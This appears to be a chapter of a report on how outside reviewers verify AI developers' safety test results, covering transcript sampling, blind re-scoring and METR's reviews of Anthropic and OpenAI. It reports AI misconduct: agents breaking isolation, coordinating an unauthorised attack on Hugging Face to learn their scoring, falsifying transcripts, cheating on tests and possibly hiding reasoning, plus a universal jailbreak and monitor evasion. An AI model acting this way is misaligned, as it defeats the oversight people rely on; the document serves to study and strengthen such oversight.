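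To check another claim, that training did not reward subversion, Apollo needs the training rewards, which OpenAI has agreed to provide, for runs in which a model had an opportunity to cheat. Random transcripts from employees' daily work would be of little help, however many Apollo read. To check the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, Apollo needs permission to experiment. It would have to make a model misbehave on purpose and see whether the monitors noticed, because a monitor that has raised no alarm may have missed any subversion that occurred.

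## How does a reviewer check a result, step by step?

A reviewer should decide what would change her mind before she reads any transcripts. After seeing a few dozen that look fine, she may be tempted to treat each problematic one as an exception.

### The claim and its runs

The reviewer starts by writing down the exact claim and what would refute it. "The model can't break into a network without expert help" is too vague, because no particular score contradicts it. "With a limit of 200 steps, the model succeeds in fewer than 50% of attempts on these 40 machines" can be tested, and fails if the corrected score reaches 50%. If the developer also argues that a richer attacker would do little better, she writes down what would refute that too, such as a score of 50% or more with a limit of 800 steps.

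Developers don't always say what evidence would count against their claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of how often, or in what way, Claude Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave for the company to conclude that it had dangerous goals. METR called this a minor issue, but without such a threshold, a developer can describe almost any amount of misbehaviour as compatible with its claim.

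Different claims also need different tests. According to OpenAI's May 2026 guidance, testers who want to know what a model can do should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. To find out whether safeguards hold, they need the strongest credible attack. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. So a developer runs the wrong test if it uses a plain comparison harness to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

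Next, the reviewer traces each number to the runs that produced it. For the 45% in the invented break-in test, she needs a list of all 200 attempts with the model version, date, settings and grade of each, and she recounts the 90 successes. This catches mistakes that careful reading would miss. Suppose 40 of the attempts came from an earlier checkpoint, which succeeded in only 10 of them. Without those, the score is 80 out of 160, or 50%.

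### Two samples

If there are too many transcripts to re-score, the reviewer draws a random sample. She should draw it herself from the full list.

Suppose there are thousands of transcripts and the developer's grader got 5% of them wrong. The chance that 60 random transcripts all have the right grade is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A sample of 60 therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

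If the reviewer finds no errors in 60 transcripts, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so she would need about 300 transcripts without errors to lower it to 1%. If she finds three errors in 60, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, and she should re-score many more.

An error rate of 5% can be enough to change a decision. In the break-in test, ten wrong grades would raise the score from 45% to 50% if all ten were successes graded as failures. The reviewer can rule this out more efficiently by drawing all 60 transcripts from the 110 failed attempts, because any missed successes must be among them. If four of the 110 were missed successes, she would have only about a 4% chance of drawing none of them. So if all 60 are real failures, she can be fairly confident that the grader missed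 at most three successes, which would put the score at no more than 46.5%. She hasn't checked for attempts that the grader wrongly passed, but correcting those would only lower the score. For a test on which the developer wants a high score, she would sample the successes instead.

She then draws a second sample of borderline cases. In the break-in test, these might be attempts that ended at the step limit, refusals, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. She will probably find more errors here, so she has to keep the two samples separate when she estimates the error rate. Suppose 50 of the 200 attempts are borderline, and she reads 20 of them and finds six errors. That suggests about 15 errors among the 50. If the other 150 attempts have no errors, the overall error rate is about 7.5%, compared with 30% in the borderline sample.

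### Re-scoring without the original grades

The reviewer should grade each transcript without knowing its earlier grade, since she might otherwise look for reasons to agree. Somebody else can remove the grades, the developer's comments and any line where the harness prints its verdict, then shuffle the transcripts. If the test compares models, that person should hide the models' names too.

The reviewer should apply the developer's own written scoring rule at this stage, even if she thinks it is a bad one. If she and the developer's grader then disagree, one of them has misapplied the rule, or the rule is unclear. She can try other rules later.

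Two reviewers are better than one if there is time. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a cancer drug trial in which a pool of at least six radiologists re-read the scans, two for each patient, without knowing which treatment the patient had received. If two careful reviewers often disagree about AI transcripts, the scoring rule probably needs rewriting before anyone relies on the score.

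### Comparing the grades

A second invented example shows why the reviewer must look at the direction of disagreements as well as their number. A developer tests whether its model admits failure. In each of 200 attempts, the model can't finish part of its task, and it passes if it plainly tells the user so. The developer chose hard cases and has promised not to release the model unless it passes at least 50% of them. An AI grader marks the attempts, and a reviewer then re-scores all 200 blind.

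| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's grader passes | 90 | 25 | 115 |
| Developer's grader fails | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

They agree on 170 attempts, or 85%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this. It is 0 if two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

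To calculate kappa, the reviewer works out how often the two would agree if each kept the same pass rate but graded at random. Both would pass 0.575 × 0.475, or 27.3% of attempts, and both would fail 0.425 × 0.525, or 22.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 49.6%. The actual agreement of 85% is 35.4 points above that, out of a possible 50.4, so kappa is 35.4 ÷ 50.4, or about 0.70.

The pass rate has fallen from 57.5% to 47.5%, so the developer can no longer release the model under its own rule, even though researchers often describe a kappa of this size as substantial agreement. The fall equals the difference between the two kinds of disagreement divided by the number of attempts, (25 − 5) ÷ 200, or 10 points. If the 30 disagreements had split evenly, 15 each way, agreement would still have been 85% and kappa still about 0.70, but both graders would have passed 52.5% of the attempts and the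 release could have gone ahead.

A 25-to-5 split is unlikely to be an accident. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 3,000 tests. The reviewer should look for a common cause in the 25 transcripts. Perhaps the grader accepts "some parts may need further work" as an admission of failure. If so, every other test that uses the same grader may have the same fault.

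The reviewer could also be too strict, so a third person should read the 30 disputed transcripts without knowing who gave which grade. Both graders passed the same 90 attempts, so the score returns to 50% if the third reader passes ten of the 30.

### What cancer trials have found

Medicine has used blind re-scoring on a large scale in cancer drug trials. Investigators at the hospitals usually judge from scans whether a tumour has shrunk or grown, and in an open-label trial they know who is getting the new drug. Companies therefore often pay for a blinded independent central review, in which outside radiologists re-read the scans without knowing the treatment. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* found that 111 of 237 late-stage trials used one to measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient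 dies.

Investigators and central reviewers differ most clearly on response rates, meaning the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount or disappear. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, found that investigators' rates were on average 24% higher than central reviewers' in mid-stage trials and 20% higher in late-stage ones. A 24% excess would turn a response rate of 25% into 31%. The mid-stage average depends heavily on one of its 31 patient groups, in which investigators counted 21 responders and central reviewers counted five. Without that group, the average excess would be about 14%. Investigators and central reviewers largely agreed on progression-free survival, perhaps because it depends on more scans per patient.

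In trials that compare two treatments, investigators tend to grade both groups generously, so most of the error cancels out. A test of an AI model against a fixed threshold has no second group, so the error from generous grading stays in the result.

Other analyses have found little systematic difference. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined 114 reports of trials in which bias should be most likely. Relative to the comparison treatment, the new drugs looked about 5% better at delaying progression when investigators assessed them than when central reviewers did, and no better on response rates. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports that local and central readers in one double-blind trial disagreed about only eight of 147 patients, and that the drug's estimated benefit was nearly the same with either set of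 readings.

*Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review (BICR)* (Tang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall difference between investigators' and independent reviewers' estimates of treatment effects across 70 studies of blood cancers. Even in the 29 studies without a comparison group, the odds of a response were only 2% higher in the investigators' assessments. Laboratory results can explain at most part of this agreement. They leave less room for opinion, and doctors can judge some blood cancers partly from them, but 23 of those 29 studies were of lymphomas, for which doctors need scans.

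A small average difference can hide larger ones in individual trials. In *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023) found an average gap of 4.4% between the investigators' readings and central review in the measured effect on progression, but in 17 of 55 comparisons the drug's effect looked more than 15% weaker on central review. The two readings agreed on whether the drug had a statistically significant effect in 40 of the 46 comparisons where this could be checked (kappa = 0.74). In five of the six disagreements, the effect was significant only in the investigators' reading. This resembles the invented honesty test, but with only six cases, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time.

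All eight of Lian's team worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, and some of Tang's worked for Pfizer. Both teams recommend fewer central reviews for some trials, which would save drug companies money if regulators agreed. Funada's team, led from Kyoto University, had no obvious financial interest and also found small differences. But only 62% of the reports that used both kinds of reader for progression-free survival gave both results. If companies are more likely to leave out a reading that disagrees, the published gap is smaller than the real one. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by including every eligible Roche trial.

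The investigators in these trials often knew that someone would re-read their scans, and Lian and colleagues accept that this may have reduced the investigators' bias. The small differences therefore don't show how investigators would behave if nobody checked. An AI developer has less reason to be careful if it doesn't expect anyone to re-score its transcripts.

Central reviewers can also be wrong. They don't examine the patients, and hospitals may stop scanning once the local doctor decides a cancer has grown, so the reviewers can't see what happened next. A reviewer of AI transcripts would have the same problem if the harness ended each attempt as soon as the grader marked it a failure, because she couldn't tell whether the model would have recovered.

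Blind re-scoring would probably change most AI results only slightly. It is most worthwhile when grading requires judgement and the score is close to a fixed threshold.

### Re-running part of the test

Old transcripts can't show what the model would have done with better tools or more time, so the reviewer also needs to re-run part of the test with stronger elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outside assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. In the break-in test, she might pick ten machines that the model never broke into and let it try again with four times as many steps.

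She should also repeat those ten at the old limit. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of success per attempt on one of them. It would fail all five original attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵) and succeed at least once in five new attempts with the same settings about two-thirds of the time. If she tried only the higher limit, she could mistake a chance success for an effect of the extra steps.

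To test safeguards, a reviewer has to act like a determined attacker. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK's AISI found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place throughout long tasks. A tester who only typed harmful questions by hand might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

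If the score is still rising at the largest budget the reviewer can test, OpenAI advises calling the score a lower bound, meaning the model's real ability may be higher. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it. If a model breaks into a machine in only 2% of attempts but each attempt costs $5, a break-in costs $250 on average, which many criminals could afford.

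The same guidance warns that testers can overstate the danger by allowing an attacker too large a budget. This is a fair point, but a developer could use it to dismiss any unwelcome result. To prepare for that argument, the reviewer can state in advance what kind of attacker she has in mind and how much that attacker could spend. She should also report the score at several budgets.

### Other reasonable scoring rules

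The reviewer then recomputes the result under other reasonable rules. Suppose that in the break-in test with its 20 crashed runs, the model refused to try in 16 of the other failed attempts and used a forbidden shortcut in eight of the successes.

| Rule | Successes | Attempts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's rule: count everything | 90 | 200 | 45.0% |
| Leave out crashes | 90 | 180 | 50.0% |
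| Leave out refusals | 90 | 184 | 48.9% |
| Leave out crashes and refusals | 90 | 164 | 54.9% |
| Count forbidden shortcuts as failures | 82 | 200 | 41.0% |

A reader who saw only the first row would think the model was safely below the 50% threshold. The range can be much wider in practice. METR's estimate of one model's time horizon was 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

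The reviewer could also cherry-pick by trying rules until one gives a striking answer. She should list the rules before calculating any scores and report the results for all of them. If the developer chose its rule before the test, that rule should remain the main one unless the reviewer can explain why it doesn't fit the claim.

### The conclusion and its limits

METR's March 2026 review is a useful example of how to write up the conclusion. METR rated most of Anthropic's main claims separately on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether it agreed. This let it agree that the risk was very low while finding significant faults in the reasoning. METR also graded its objections by how likely they were to change the overall conclusion. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence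 a board would not have when deciding whether to release a new model.

In the break-in test, the reviewer might report that she found no missed successes in 60 random failures, but that excluding the crashed runs raises the score to 50%. She might add that when the model retried ten machines it had failed to break into, it succeeded on three with four times as many steps and on none at the old limit. She could then conclude that the evidence doesn't clearly show the model is below the threshold, and that a patient attacker would do better than the 45% score. She should also mention that she didn't check whether the practice machines resemble real networks.

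OpenAI's guidance lists what an outside evaluator should disclose about tests like this one, in which a model acts over many steps.

| What to disclose | In the break-in test |
|---|---|
| The claim | The model succeeds in fewer than 50% of attempts |
| The content of the test | 40 practice machines, each with a deliberate weakness |
| The system tested | Model version, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards |
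| The budget | Steps, tokens, attempts, time, cost and, where possible, cost per success |
| Elicitation | How testers tried to bring out the model's ability, and how closely the set-up matches the broader claim |
| Validity checks | How they looked for cheating, refusals, memorised answers and deliberate underperformance, and how any cases changed the result |

The guidance also recommends that evaluators look for broken tasks, such as ones with missing files or a wrong answer key. To address memorised answers, it recommends using private or new tasks where possible and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

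Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows how the last row of the table can add information that the score leaves out. According to OpenAI, Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might stop its release or cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it didn't appear to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in a version without the threat.

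OpenAI wrote this guidance about outside tests of models like its own, so it has an interest in what evaluators report. Its advice on elicitation doesn't only serve that interest, because stronger elicitation raises scores for dangerous abilities as well as the scores that help sell a model. However, the list of disclosures omits who chose the transcripts, what the developer refused to provide and who paid the evaluator, and evaluators may leave out details for security or confidentiality. In a footnote, OpenAI also says that the guidance doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment or for what a model tends to do. The guidance is therefore more useful for the break-in test than for the honesty test, where grading needs more judgement.

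### Signs of a weak review

Readers can often recognise a weak review without seeing any transcripts. One sign is that the developer chose the sample. If the grader got ten of 200 transcripts wrong, the developer could hand over only the other 190, and the reviewer would find no errors. A helpful employee might also skew the sample by accident, by picking transcripts that are easy to follow. The reviewer should explain who drew the sample and how.

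Another sign is that every score in the review comes from the developer. The reviewer may have studied the test's design carefully, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a design review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Even a reviewer who did re-score may give only an overall agreement rate, in which case readers should ask how many disagreements went each way.

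A review that states no limits is also a reason for caution, because no reviewer can check everything. Such basic details are often missing even in medicine. In 50 of the 237 cancer trials covered by *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, it was unclear who had assessed progression or whether they knew which treatment each patient had received.

The dates can also show that the reviewer had no time to re-run anything. Reading 60 transcripts takes about ten hours at ten minutes each, and getting an unfamiliar harness to work may take much longer. A reviewer who receives the developer's report on Thursday for a launch on Monday can still check the arithmetic and the reasoning. She should tell the board that this is all she did, or its members may assume that somebody repeated the test.

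## What have reviews of developers' results found so far?

Anthropic has given METR three safety arguments to review. METR agreed with the overall conclusion of each but criticised the reasoning. These reviews make up most of the public record. METR has also assessed the risk from AI agents inside four companies, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

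| Published | What the reviewers examined | Time | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low | About ten weeks | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one structured interview | Agreed |
| March 2026 | A similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | Three weeks | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, with two major objections |
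| May 2026 | Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Seven weeks | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | Agreed, but only with the help of outside evidence |
| May 2026 | Whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments | A one-month window | Internal models with raw chains of thought, non-public information | Small ones were plausible, highly robust ones were not |
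| August 2026 | How OpenAI's agents behaved during the attack on Hugging Face | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine researchers | About 700 agents took part |

### METR's agreement has become more conditional

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage, which it defined as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or escaping the company's control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

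METR accepted the conclusion for all nine. It had more doubts about the claims that the model couldn't hide its reasoning and had no dangerous goals. A model might learn during training to act on a bad motive without stating it, much as a person acts on instinct, and even a weak model could be capable of this. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4 and judged the evidence as a whole rigorous enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. METR saw a draft of the internal Alignment Stress-Testing team's review while working on its own review, so the two teams' agreement about the risk was not fully independent.

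By February 2026 Anthropic was making a similar argument about a more capable model, Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though this time it had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them as tests, or how that changed its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. In its own tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it used different set-ups and detection methods for the two models. The second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own.

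METR rated itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's assessment. Another of the four claims, that the assessment had found no evidence of such goals, means much less if the model could have hidden them. In that case, Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on its belief that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and on limits to what the model could do without anyone noticing. METR agreed that those limits existed but found significant faults in the argument for them.

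METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research well enough to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion because its own tests supported it, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

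In about seven months, METR went from finding Anthropic's evidence sufficient to needing other evidence to reach the same verdict. The comparison is rough, because automated research is a different danger from sabotage. But the trend makes sense, because a developer can most easily show that a model is safe by showing that it fails at hard tasks, and by early 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

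### What METR's questions turned up

During the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad reasoning, the model may learn to keep acting on that reasoning without writing it down, which would make its chain of thought look more innocent than it should. Anthropic answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that it might not have been.

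Anthropic revised parts of its report and later described, in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with such pressure. It attributed the original answer to internal miscommunication. If that is right, nobody was trying to mislead METR, but a reviewer who trusted the company's first answer would still have got an important fact wrong.

METR had tried to guard against this by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had done only one of these interviews, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, because if one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, METR would have had a 90% chance of choosing someone who didn't.

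The Opus 4.6 review revealed methodological problems in Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments, which measure how well a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately about the problems and said the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments, which seems the right response.

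METR also learned that an automated scan of Anthropic's training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, and METR was largely satisfied. Neither problem undermined the overall conclusion.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate its research was a survey of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR obtained the wording and found that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

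If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is not "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The survey's framing may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy, and staff were told at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor fault, and it is hard to say how much a heading affects people who use the model every day.

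Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the tally. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

In March, METR understood that all five employees had changed their answers. By the second review, Anthropic had told METR that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the original answer was "clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but an accurate summary would be that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

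METR's most important criticism, which would apply even to a perfect survey, was that ruling out full automation might not be enough to call the risk low. A model might do all the programming, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. It could then speed up AI development enormously without replacing the researchers, and much of the danger comes from that speed.

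### What Anthropic changed

METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's arguments, one about the text it originally received and one that accounted for revisions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version. Publishing both is good practice, because a reader who sees only the last version can't tell how much the reviewer improved the report.

METR calls a fault "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and "minor" if it is very unlikely to change that conclusion. It found no "critical" faults, meaning faults serious enough to make it disagree. The totals for the two 2026 reviews come from counting the faults listed in each version.

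| Argument reviewed | Significant faults before revision | After | Minor faults before revision | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 36 | 21 |

The number of significant faults fell by about a third, and the number of minor ones by about two-fifths. The share of the original faults that disappeared is somewhat higher, because some of the faults in the final 2025 review were new.

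In its first draft on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning. METR objected that they could also arise in other stages of training. After Anthropic revised the text, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that the company's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR also withdrew a complaint that Anthropic hadn't made clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage, but it kept both of its major objections.

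The changes to the automated-research section were smaller. METR dropped one significant fault because it expected Anthropic to explain the missing survey answer, and one minor fault because it expected the company to describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest". METR wrote this version before seeing the revised text, so readers would have to check whether Anthropic made the changes.

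Most of the problems Anthropic fixed needed only rewriting. The remaining objections generally called for new experiments, such as measuring how often a model recognises a test, and nobody could have done much of that between 25 February, when METR shared its draft, and 3 March, when Anthropic sent back the revised report. METR also recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%. Paired reviews written a few days apart can't show whether a developer carries out advice like this. A later review could start by listing the earlier recommendations and what became of each.

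The 2025 review had a clearer effect on practice. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and found the company's proposed steps for future models promising. Anthropic said in its report that working with METR had sped up some changes.

Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's next report. Anthropic kept its estimate for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. The new report covered newer models, so this doesn't show that METR was wrong to agree with Anthropic in the spring.

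The same report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, which led Anthropic to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the chapters on those weapons in the February report. No outside reviewer had looked, and it is impossible to know whether one would have found the gap. Zvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

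### Four companies at once

The *Frontier Risk Report* was more ambitious because METR did not start from a developer's argument. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies before it published a joint one. It tied the assessment to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 rather than to a model launch. This suits dangers that arise inside a company, where an agent can cause harm long before anyone sells it.

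METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, which was less comfortable for the companies than its verdicts on Anthropic's reports. METR also expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the months after it published the finding. The attack on Hugging Face began less than two months after publication. OpenAI's staff had started the agents themselves, so it was not quite a rogue deployment, but the agents then spent days working together on something nobody had authorised. METR's warning therefore looks reasonable in hindsight, though it did not predict that particular attack.

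METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents, and succeeded with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because Anthropic could monitor a model's planning in a way it did not monitor the researcher's. Later that year, METR and Redwood also found faults in OpenAI's monitoring system.

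These tests of working safeguards gave clearer results than the reviews of written arguments. A reviewer who reads an argument can usually say only that it is weaker than the developer thinks, while a reviewer who gets past a monitor has shown the developer a flaw to fix.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a narrower purpose, which was to answer seven questions about what OpenAI's agents had done and why. OpenAI agreed on 29 July 2026 to let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher do this. OpenAI itself added one of the questions, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

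Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test would be scored. The investigators' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

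The length of the investigation made a large difference. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check whether these were enough, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also revised their report significantly, so a two-day investigation would have produced a poorer account.

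Three people still could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. At one day each, that would have taken 1,300 person-days, and the team had at most 18. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

The investigators trusted the agents less than human researchers because the agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly malicious act as fairly innocent. The investigators spot-checked what they could but expected that other errors remained.

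GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model as the analyst would have removed this worry, though OpenAI might have objected to showing its transcripts to a competitor's model.

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but future reviewers will have to check whether a transcript is genuine before they re-score it.

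Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", and the limits the investigators described largely support this. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and it was outside their remit to assess whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes were effective. Their report is therefore a poor source on why the company failed to stop the agents, though a good one on what the agents did. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that investigators should have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and that the law should require this if companies refuse.

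### Why do reviewers keep agreeing?

The simplest explanation is that the developer was right. The models of 2025 and early 2026 probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe on their own, so "very low" may have been the correct answer even when the argument for it was poor. Nothing since then contradicts this, but that is weak evidence. Even if the true chance of a catastrophe had been 5% a year, which is far from very low, the chance of seeing none in the ten months after Opus 4.6 came out would have been about 96%.

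METR and Anthropic may also share assumptions. METR's staff include former employees of the leading developers, and both organisations treat a model's limited ability, and the good behaviour of earlier models, as reasons for confidence. However, METR did challenge several of Anthropic's assumptions, especially that its tests would reveal a model's real behaviour. A more troubling assumption is that someone would have noticed a serious problem. METR twice treated the lack of reported problems with Opus 4.6 as evidence in the model's favour. Other Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations from April onwards, and nobody noticed until July. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that problems can go unreported because nobody has looked for them.

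Selection could produce the same pattern. Anthropic volunteered all three of the written arguments that METR reviewed, and a developer with a weaker case has good reason not to ask for a review. A bad review of one of these arguments would have been hard to hide completely, because Anthropic let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way. In the four-company assessment, however, a fifth company could have joined and left without anyone outside knowing. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that its need for good relations with companies affected such decisions.

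Limited access seems to be the main explanation for what the reviews found. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's arguments don't mention re-scoring the company's transcripts or re-running its tests, although METR did draw on tests of its own. It mostly read, asked questions and judged whether the conclusion followed. A reviewer who works this way will find weak reasoning far more often than wrong numbers. When METR pressed for details about training or asked for the survey's wording, it found factual mistakes. To its credit, Anthropic volunteered the problems with SHADE-Arena in correspondence, and METR might not have discovered them alone.

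The reviews so far are therefore decent evidence that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that developers' test results are accurate. Reviewers have deeper access in METR's later work at Anthropic, including its October assessment, and in the pilots now under way at OpenAI. If earlier reviewers found few factual errors mainly because their access was limited, these reviews should find more.

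### Has a review ever stopped a release?

Nobody has publicly reported that an outside review stopped or delayed a model's release. Most of the reviews described here could not have done so. Opus 4 and 4.1 were already in use when METR reviewed them. METR began its work on Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, several days after the launch, and finished its review of the automated-research argument more than two months later. The investigation at OpenAI followed an attack.

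Outsiders have also tested models before release, which is a different task from reviewing the developer's results. In 2025 Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and never released that version to the public. It released a later version, which it said had largely overcome the problem, but it did not say that the advice had changed the launch date. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and judged it below OpenAI's Critical threshold, so METR gave OpenAI no reason to delay the release.

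In the known cases where developers held back a release, they made the decision internally. Press reports attribute the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's own tests. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had delayed models, but he did not say whether an outsider's findings had prompted any of the delays. The committee could disclose this without naming the models.

METR's May 2026 review drew on METR's own tests and on evidence from public use, which no reviewer has before a launch. The review suggests that without these, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if the answers had been unconvincing, would have rated some of the faults critical. Anthropic would then have had to find better evidence, delay the release, or release the model over METR's objection.

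## Who controls publication, and what happens when reviewer and developer disagree?

A developer that releases a model over a reviewer's objection risks embarrassment only if others hear about the objection. The reviewer's contract largely determines whether they do. It can grant or withhold four separate rights: to reach her own conclusion, to publish it, to publish the evidence for it, and to say what the developer made her leave out.

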